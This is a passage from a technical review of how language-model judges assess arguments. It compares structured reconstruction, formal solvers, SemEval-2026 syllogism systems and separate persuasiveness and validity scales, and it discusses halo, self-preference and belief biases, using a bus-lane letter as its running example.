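Every score rose, by an average of 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. Nearly half of the total gain came from legal arguments. But a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary instruction training scored 65.4 on legal arguments without learning any reconstructions, and learning them lowered its score to 61.8. Learning them improved its scores on five of the other six tasks.

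Models trained on unstructured analyses of the same arguments did worse on all seven tasks than models trained on reconstructions. This suggests that the structure helps, but a different language model wrote the unstructured analyses, so they may also have been of lower quality.

Ryu and colleagues left fallacious arguments out of the training data because including them made results on later tasks worse. They explain that those tasks contain few fallacies. A model that judges arguments will see many, and if it has learned only from fallacy-free arguments, it might become too ready to supply whatever premise makes an argument work. The tasks also don't vary the wording of an argument while keeping its content, so the gains aren't direct evidence about rhetorical bias.

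### Content effects in a competition

The best evidence that formal structure reduces a bias concerns content effects, in which a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid. In a 2026 task on these effects at SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, systems had to judge whether syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions were valid, in English and in a set of twelve languages. In a harder version, they also had to separate the relevant premises from irrelevant ones.

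The competition's measure of bias, the total content effect, is the average of two gaps in accuracy, in percentage points:

- the gap between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity
- the gap between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility

The second gap can arise even when belief has no influence. Suppose a judge correctly classifies every invalid syllogism but only 90% of the valid ones, regardless of plausibility. Its gaps are 0 and 10, so its total content effect is 5, even though its only fault is that it is too strict.

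*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo et al., 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each syllogism with the letters A, B and C, in sentences such as "All A are B". A program then identified the syllogism's form and looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, out of 256 possible. For languages other than English, an extra step first translated words such as "all" and "some" into English.

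| Test | Model alone: accuracy, content effect | Rewritten and parsed | With the English step |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4%, 2.13 | 100%, 0 | – |
| English, irrelevant premises added | 95.8%, 5.0 | 98.9%, 2.0 | – |
| Twelve languages | 96.9%, 4.16 | 96.9%, 3.12 | 100%, 0 |
| Twelve languages, irrelevant premises added | 87.0%, 7.29 | 90.6%, 7.47 | 90.6%, 3.00 |

The system removed all the measured bias in plain English syllogisms and cut it from 5.0 to 2.0 when there were irrelevant premises. Its F1 score for picking out the relevant premises fell slightly, from 98.9 to 95.4 out of 100. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar parser and table and also got a perfect score.

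These reductions involve very few mistakes. The harder English test had 190 items, so the fall from 5.0 to 2.0 corresponds to about eight wrong verdicts becoming two. On the plain English test, two other teams had an accuracy of 99.48%, which is a single mistake, and a content effect of 1.06. One mistake always makes the groups unequal, whatever caused it. The competition's combined score, as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives it, then exaggerates the difference:

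combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

That one mistake lowered the two teams' scores from a possible 100 to 57.7.

Most of the benefit may also be possible without a solver or parser. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms that used abstract placeholders instead of real things. The model judged validity directly, with 96.3% accuracy and a content effect of 2.15.

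Even for syllogisms, the right answer can depend on a convention. Muhamad and colleagues say a plausible conclusion misled the model in this example: no bikes are cars, all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. The model called the argument valid, and the official answer is "invalid". But if any bikes exist, the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion. Several forms in the lookup table, such as "All A are B, all A are C, so some C are B", are also valid only if the things named exist. The model's answer is therefore defensible, and the program rejected the argument only because it lacks the usual three-term structure.

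### Why an instruction may not separate validity from belief

Telling the judge to ignore whether the conclusion is true would be simpler, but earlier attempts to reduce content effects by prompting or training worked only partly, according to Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* The study by Bertolazzi and colleagues suggests why.

They examined the internal activity of ten models just before each answer. They subtracted the average activity before "invalid" answers from the average before "valid" answers to get a direction that represents validity inside the model. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from judgments of whether single statements were true. They measured how similar the two directions were on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For their two main models, the similarity was between 0.48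 and 0.64. The similarity between validity and two unrelated concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13.

The overlap affects what the models answer. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the plausibility direction to a model's activity during a validity task, many verdicts flipped. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity. An instruction to judge only validity may fail because the model's internal signal for validity is partly a signal for truth. The models showed content effects even though the prompts asked them to judge validity, but none of the experiments tested an explicit warning about believable conclusions.

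The step-by-step reasoning that reduced the content effect did not significantly change the similarity. It seems to help a model work around the overlap without removing it. Directly correcting the activity in one layer lowered the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.07, with almost no change in accuracy. This correction requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial judges don't have.

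Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training data, in which valid arguments usually also have true premises. They did not study style, but if good arguments also tend to be well written, models might confuse validity with style in the same way.

### The bus-lane argument in formulas

Syllogisms suit this method because everything relevant in them is already explicit, which isn't true of the bus-lane letter. To translate the letter, let F stand for "traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after the lanes opened", L for "the lanes cut traffic" and O for "something else reduced traffic that year". The symbol → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

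| Premises | Does L follow? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| F | No | F is true and L is false |
| F, F → (L ∨ O) | No | F and O are true and L is false |
| F, F → (L ∨ O), ¬O | Yes | None |

Translating the letter is useful even before the solver returns a result. The second premise is that the fall had some cause, which rules out a random fluctuation. An informal reconstruction can easily omit this assumption, but the argument fails the solver's check without it. The counterexample in the second row also describes the kind of case a critic should look for, such as a new ring road.

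Once the model adds the premise ¬O, that nothing else reduced traffic, the solver finds the argument valid. As with charitable repair in an ordinary reconstruction, the dispute is now over whether the added premise is true. The solver has no information about ring roads, so the model has to rate ¬O, and the letter's tone or the model's opinions about bus lanes can affect that rating.

The solver will also pass any argument whose premises contradict each other. Suppose the writer concedes that a ring road reduced traffic, but the model still adds ¬O as a premise. The premises can't all be true, so no counterexample exists, and the solver would pass L, ¬L or any other conclusion. *ReviewScore*'s loop checks for circular proofs, and an evaluator should also use the solver to check that the premises can all be true.

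### Arguments that are not deductive

Most everyday arguments aim to make a conclusion likely, not certain. The engine by Ryu and colleagues makes them strictly valid by adding a conditional premise:

| Type | Stated premises | Added premise |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Traffic fell on nine of the ten streets that got bus lanes | If it fell on nine of ten, bus lanes generally cut traffic |
| Analogical | Main Street is like Station Road, where bus lanes cut traffic | If the streets are alike in these respects, the lanes cut traffic on Main Street too |
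| Expert opinion | A traffic engineer says that the lanes cut traffic | If a traffic engineer says so, it is true |

The added premise in each row contains the whole question of how strong the argument is. If S is the stated evidence and C the conclusion, the added premise is S → C, which is false only when S is true and C is false. Once we take S as given, S → C is true exactly when C is true, and so:

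P(S → C | S) = P(C | S)

The right-hand side is the degree of support that the judge was supposed to rate, so the translation and the solver have added nothing. The premise ¬O in the bus-lane argument is better because it is a specific claim that people can investigate.

The conditional can also make a good argument look bad. Engineers are sometimes wrong, so "if a traffic engineer says so, it is true" is false as a general rule. *ReviewScore* counts an argument as misinformed if even one premise is false, so every appeal to an expert reconstructed this way would count as misinformed, including the reasonable ones. A weaker conclusion avoids this. Ryu and colleagues list a template for appeals to popular opinion that concludes only that there is "a reason in favor" of the claim. But a solver can't determine how strong that reason is or combine it with the other evidence.

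### How translation errors become judging errors

The solver's verdict is correct only for the formulas it receives. If the model uses one symbol for both "traffic fell" and "the lanes cut traffic", the conclusion repeats a premise and a weak argument becomes valid. If the model uses different symbols for "traffic fell" and "traffic dropped", a valid argument can fail because the solver treats them as separate claims.

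Such errors occurred even with simple syllogisms. In one valid argument, the premises were that not every dog is a poodle and that every dog is a canine, and the conclusion was that some canines are not poodles. The French version used *chien* for both "dog" and "canine", which left only two terms, and Muhamad and colleagues' parser rejected it when they skipped the English step. Such errors are much of the reason parsing alone helped so little in other languages. The rewriting step also made the opposite error, using an irrelevant premise to build a valid form from an invalid argument.

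A loop like *ReviewScore*'s makes errors in favour of an argument more likely to survive than errors against it. The model tries again if a translation wrongly makes an argument invalid, but an argument wrongly made valid passes the solver, and only the faithfulness check can catch the mistake. A language model does that check, and as earlier experiments showed, models often miss small changes such as a deleted hedge. The error rate of about 1% that Ryu and colleagues found is encouraging, but it applies to translating a tidy list of premises into formulas, which is probably easier than turning a heated letter into that list.

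*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) combined the verdicts of five prompted models with a solver, so that a failed translation doesn't determine the answer by itself. An argument judge could similarly send a case to a person whenever the solver and a direct rating disagree.

A solver can also help with the earlier test for rhetoric, which compares the reconstructions of the plain and confident versions of an argument. After an evaluator matches the symbols by hand, the solver can check whether the two sets of premises are equivalent. If they aren't, the solver's result for the confident version may be no fairer than a direct rating.

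## Scoring persuasiveness and validity separately

A judge that gives only a validity score may raise it because the argument is persuasive. Asking for a separate persuasiveness score gives the judge somewhere else to record that impression. The idea is plausible, but it depends on judges keeping the two scores apart, which they often fail to do.

### How far the two scores can diverge

Scoring persuasiveness and validity separately is useful only if the two scores often differ. In the debates on British politics that Robinson and colleagues collected, the most persuasive debaters rarely won under formal rules. The gap was wider for the more elaborate model set-ups, in which several model calls proposed sentences and another call picked the most persuasive ones. We would expect this if selecting for persuasiveness does little to improve the reasoning.

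Some of the gap may come from differences in measurement. Crowdworkers judged excerpts of four turns, while the formal rules were applied to whole debates. The 13 humans took part in only about five debates each, so their positions in the formal ranking are uncertain. All the debates were also on one topic.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another only slightly, at 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The persuasiveness ranking is still informative because each pair of debaters received 42 verdicts. An evaluator can't check a judge's persuasiveness scores by asking one or two colleagues, because persuasiveness is an average over many readers and any single reader may be far from that average.

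### Two scales for the bus-lane letter

Each scale needs written anchors, which describe what particular scores mean:

| Score | Persuasiveness: how many of ten undecided readers would accept the conclusion? | Validity: if the stated premises were true, how well would they support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One at most | Not at all |
| 4 | Four | A little, but obvious alternative explanations remain |
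| 7 | Seven | Well, because they rule out the most obvious alternatives |
| 10 | All ten | Completely, because the conclusion could not be false |

Clarity and fluency do not appear in either scale. The validity scale also requires the judge to assume the stated premises are true, so doubts about the traffic count should not lower that score.

By these anchors, reasonable scores for the bus-lane examples would be:

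| Argument | Persuasiveness | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Original letter | 6 | 4 |
| Original letter in neutral wording | 4 | 4 |
| Traffic stayed level on similar streets, plain wording | 6 | 7 |
| Traffic stayed level on similar streets, confident wording | 7 | 7 |
| Traffic fell on similar streets too, plain wording | 3 | 2 |
| Traffic fell on similar streets too, confident wording | 4 | 2 |

The validity scores follow from the anchors, but the persuasiveness scores are guesses about readers. The remark about people who enjoy gridlock might put readers off and make the original letter less persuasive than the neutral version. The original letter and the plain argument with the comparison streets both score 6 for persuasiveness, although their validity scores differ by three points.

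Anchors don't make different judges use a scale in the same way. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam with the same rubric. The harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient judge's, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Rewording the rubric hardly changed how the judges ranked by harshness on the Portuguese essays, but it changed the ranking considerably in a similar test on English essays.

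Human-scored examples can correct part of this. When Sunkavalli adjusted each judge by its average error on 30 human-scored essays, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 162. Using 100 essays lowered it only to 160, so an evaluator who wants to set a pass mark for validity should have people score about 30 arguments first. A ranking by a single judge doesn't need the correction, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount. The correction has to be redone when the model changes, because one update, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 133 points.

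### Checking that the scores are separate

The earlier test set can also be used when persuasiveness and validity are scored separately. The validity score should stay the same when an argument is reworded to sound more confident, and drop when a flaw is inserted. The persuasiveness score may change in both cases. Some readers will notice the flaw and be less persuaded, so a drop in both scores isn't a sign that one is influencing the other.

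The correlation between a judge's persuasiveness and validity scores is a poor test of whether it separates the two qualities. Good reasoning convinces some readers, so even a perfect judge's scores should correlate to some extent. Human scores can show roughly how much correlation to expect. *Webis-ArgQuality-20* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) provides separate scores for rhetorical and logical quality for 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, based on about 42,000 pairwise comparisons. If a judge's two scores correlate much more strongly than these do, the judge is probably giving nearly the same score twice. A correlation similar to the human one doesn't prove that the judge separates the two qualities, because people may also let one quality influence their score for the other.

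For the same reason, it would be a mistake to correct the validity score by subtracting a fraction of the persuasiveness score. An argument that convinces readers *because* it compares Main Street with similar streets would lose points for its best premise.

To show that the second scale helps, the evaluator also has to run the same judge on the same arguments while prompting it to score only validity, then compare the results. The made-up figures below show a possible result. Changes for confident wording are relative to the paraphrase control, and changes for the flaw are relative to the plain version.

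| Prompt | Confident wording: persuasiveness | Confident wording: validity | Inserted flaw: validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity only | – | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Both scores, and the second scale helps | +1.5 | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Both scores, no benefit | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Both scores, over-correction | +1.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Both scores, validity collapses | +1.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

In the third row, the judge scores confident wording as more persuasive, but that wording still raises the validity score as much as before. An evaluator who looked only at the persuasiveness column might think that the separation had worked. The fourth row could arise if the judge treats a request for two scores as a sign that they should differ, and so gives persuasive arguments lower validity scores. In the last row, the validity score doesn't change with style, but it hardly changes with flaws either.

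No known study has run this comparison on arguments, so there is no direct evidence that adding a persuasiveness score reduces the effect of rhetoric on the validity score. Related experiments show how well judges score different qualities independently in general, and whether scoring each quality in a separate call helps.

### Halo in essay scores

The main threat to the two-scale design is the halo effect, in which one general impression raises or lowers every score. This effect is hard to measure because an essay with good grammar often has good arguments too, so high scores for both may be correct. In Sunkavalli's audit, the raw correlations between a judge's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, and much of that correlation reflects real differences between stronger and weaker writers.

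Sunkavalli's statistic therefore looks at what is left after a prediction. The judges scored each essay on five competencies, from 0 to 200 each. A statistical model predicts every sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's harshness and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If the model predicts 120 for two competencies and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are +40. When this happens often, the residuals correlate, and the halo statistic is the average correlation over the ten possible pairs of competencies:

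halo = average of corr(residual on competency *i*, residual on competency *j*), for *i* ≠ *j*

A value of 0 means that an unexpectedly high score on one competency doesn't help predict the others. The 12 judges averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The overlap is typically modest, but it varies enough to matter when choosing a judge. The statistic can't distinguish a halo effect from a real correlation between competencies.

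It is unclear whether people do any better. Sunkavalli first compared these figures with those of trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The humans had values of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the models seemed to have at least as much halo. But the essays and rubrics were different. When models and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, the result reversed:

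| Essay set | Models' halo: median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli still treats the question as open, because the human values depend heavily on how they are calculated. The same raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when the prediction used only human scores, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also used the models' scores. One likely reason is that 11 models outnumbered two people in the second calculation. If a person liked an essay more than the models did, all of that person's sub-scores would exceed the prediction, which would look like halo even if the person was right.

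An evaluator can reduce halo without settling that question. For six of the cheaper models, scoring each competency in its own call lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. Separate calls may also help keep a validity score independent of a persuasiveness score. But a lower correlation doesn't guarantee more accurate scores, since adding random noise to each sub-score would lower it too.

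### One call or two

A language model writes its output one token at a time, so the first score can influence the second but not the other way round. If persuasiveness comes first, the judge records how compelling the argument is before rating its validity, as the remedy requires, but a high persuasiveness score may also pull the validity score up. If validity comes first, any benefit to that score has to come from the prompt's description of the persuasiveness scale. The order may matter less for models that reason at length before answering.

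With two calls, the evaluator decides whether to include the first score in the second prompt. Including it brings back the risk that one score influences the other, and making two calls costs more than making one. Leaving it out removes that risk. But if the validity prompt doesn't mention persuasiveness at all, the result is an ordinary validity rating that the persuasiveness score can't have improved, because the judge can use a second scale as an outlet only when the prompt mentions it.

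A compromise is to ask for validity in its own call and add a sentence such as "A separate score records how persuasive this argument is, so leave that out of yours." This is similar to telling the judge to ignore rhetoric, which had little effect in earlier experiments, so an evaluator should compare it with both that instruction and a plain validity prompt.

#### When the criteria conflict

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant comparison of judging criteria in one call with judging them in several, although its judges compared answers to questions about images. Annotators chose the better answer on each criterion separately, and the researchers mostly kept cases where one answer was better on one criterion and the other was better on another. Persuasiveness and validity conflict in the same way when a bad argument is well written.

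Four models then judged the pairs, using either a separate call for each criterion or one call for all of them. The table covers cases with a conflict, where the annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. A judge "noticed" the conflict if it also preferred different answers on those two criteria, and "resolved" it if it agreed with the annotators on both.

| Judge | Open-ended tasks, noticed: separate → joint | Open-ended tasks, resolved | Reasoning tasks, noticed | Reasoning tasks, resolved |
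|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% → 39% | 45% → 26% | 84% → 59% | 55% → 35% |
| GPT-5 | 63% → 61% | 39% → 44% | 79% → 83% | 57% → 62% |
| o4-mini | 65% → 59% | 43% → 40% | 83% → 77% | 66% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% → 63% | 38% → 41% | 76% → 57% | 52% → 40% |

GPT-4o did much worse in the joint call than in separate calls. On open-ended tasks, its joint call resolved 26% of conflicts, about the 25% expected from two random binary guesses. GPT-5 resolved more conflicts in the joint call than in separate calls, and the other two models had mixed results. Judges detected fewer conflicts in the joint call in seven of the eight comparisons, despite a prompt instruction not to let one criterion influence another.

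In one example of this leak, the question asked for a man's age bracket and hairstyle. One answer gave a single decade as requested but invented "period attire", while the other invented nothing but gave too wide an age range. In separate calls, o4-mini preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, as did the annotators. When it judged both criteria in one call, it counted the wide age range against the second answer under completeness and again under accuracy. An argument judge could similarly credit the letter's certainty under persuasiveness and then count it as support under validity.

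#### When they mostly agree

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for separate calls than for a joint call. Twelve models compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). Separate calls lowered the average score by a negligible 0.2 points when the judges gave no written reasons. When the judges had to give a reason before each verdict, the average fell by 3.0 points and every judge did worse.

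The two studies differ in how often the criteria conflict. In *PRIMEAPE*, the annotators preferred different answers on different specific criteria in only 10% of pairs, compared with 74% of cases in *Multi-Crit*. If one answer is better in most respects, a judge that lets a general impression decide every criterion will usually be right, so preventing halo gains little. One person also labelled all five criteria for each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, so the human labels may contain halo too, which would favour judges with the same halo.

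The conflicting cases matter most for rhetorical bias, so *Multi-Crit* is probably the better guide to whether a judge can separate the scores. *PRIMEAPE* is a useful warning that separate calls could slightly reduce accuracy, with no visible benefit, in a collection of student essays where good writing and good reasoning go together.

The loss with written reasons could also occur when separate scoring is combined with reconstruction, because the judge writes the reconstruction before its validity score. In *PRIMEAPE*, separate calls produced reasons twice as long as those from the joint call, and those reasons supported the annotators' verdict slightly less often. Reconstruction is a more specific task than general justification, so it may not have the same effect. The safest course is to test the validity call with and without a reconstruction.

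Mikhailov and colleagues also cite work in which the order of the criteria changed the scores in joint calls. An evaluator who uses one call should therefore try both orders on the same arguments and choose the one in which confident wording affects the validity score less, as long as flaws in the argument still lower that score.

#### Reading the whole rubric at once

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly tested whether cheap classifiers, which return only probabilities, could replace LLM judges. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts, either one criterion at a time or with the whole rubric at once. The classifiers could often replace the LLMs in both modes, which suggests that the number of calls doesn't affect every result.

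The judges also made the same mistakes. When Jev, one of the classifiers, was most confident but wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The judges were scoring one criterion at a time, so separating the criteria doesn't make different judges' errors independent. An evaluator therefore can't count on a second model from another company to catch a validity score inflated by rhetoric.

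Scoring persuasiveness and validity in separate calls is at least affordable. Rao and Callison-Burch note that judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost by a much smaller factor. With only two scales, separate scoring adds one call per argument.

#### Several narrow questions

Another way to keep out a general impression is to split the verdict into narrower ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried this on judges that favour their own answers. They paired answers of about equal quality, counted how often a judge chose its own in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose another model's answer in comparable pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs and other models' answers in 43%, a self-preference of 0.31.

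In the new scheme, the judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. Across four judges with strong self-preference, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was below 20%. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. Asking them to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

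The narrower questions may not explain the whole reduction, because the paper describes the original method in two ways. In one place, the judge picks one of two answers by letter, and in another, it scores each answer alone on the same five criteria. If the second description is right, the original method already used separate criteria, and the improvement came from making the judge choose between two answers on each criterion. The new method also adds the five choices into one score, whereas a two-scale judge keeps persuasiveness out of the validity score.

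The validity scale for arguments could similarly be split into smaller questions, such as whether a premise is relevant and whether another explanation is still possible. These are harder to answer from a general impression than "how valid is this argument?", though no experiment here tested them.

### When belief affects both scores

The strongest evidence against relying on a second scale comes from *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested persuasiveness ratings. The researchers built a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments that take different sides on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation, and told the judges to rate only the rhetoric. The judges still gave higher scores to claims that agreed with the beliefs they had learned in training, and a bare assertion on the favoured side could score higher than a well-made argument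 on the other.

Separate scoring requires a judge to rate validity without letting rhetoric affect the score. These judges had the reverse task of rating rhetoric while ignoring their own opinions, and they failed despite an explicit instruction. Giving persuasiveness its own scale therefore doesn't guarantee that it won't affect the validity score.

A judge's beliefs can also raise both scores together. For example, a judge that favours bus lanes may find the letter both more persuasive and more valid. This would look like a halo effect from good prose, but neutral rewriting wouldn't remove it.

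In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the judge identified an argument as weak but raised its score anyway. The judge's written comments may therefore be more useful than its scores. If a judge writes that a ring road could explain the fall in traffic but still gives the argument 8 for validity, the evaluator has reason to distrust the 8. A routine check for high scores next to serious objections would find such cases without a second model.

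Changing the prompt probably can't remove all of the bias, because much of it comes from training. Zahraei and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one, amplified the bias more than any other training stage. Training on safety data moved the bias to other topics instead of eliminating it. They also found the bias in fact-checking, essay scoring and debate judging, so it isn't confined to questions about persuasion.

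Readers' beliefs should affect a persuasiveness score, because the score on the scale above predicts how many undecided readers would accept the conclusion, and readers accept familiar claims more easily. The model makes an error when it treats its own beliefs as the readers'. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes a way to test for this. A model reads a post and a reply that challenges it, then predicts whether the reply changed the poster's mind, and the researchers compare the prediction with what the poster reported. The model makes this prediction both as an outside observer and in the role of the poster, which can reveal whether defending a view makes it harder to convince. The researchers also count false positives and missed changes of mind separately. A judge that overrates arguments it agrees with should produce more false positives for those arguments.

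For the validity score, the evaluator can use mirrored arguments. The counterpart to the better bus-lane argument would be:

> Traffic on Main Street rose 12% in the year after the bus lanes opened. On similar streets without bus lanes it stayed level. So the lanes increased traffic.

The two arguments use the same reasoning, so both should get 7 for validity. If the judge gives 7 to the argument for bus lanes and 5 to the matching argument against them, a bias toward bus lanes has probably affected the score. Writing each argument once in plain wording and once in confident wording gives four versions, which is enough to distinguish a preference for one side from a preference for one style. The persuasiveness scores may reasonably differ between the two sides, since readers can find one conclusion easier to accept.
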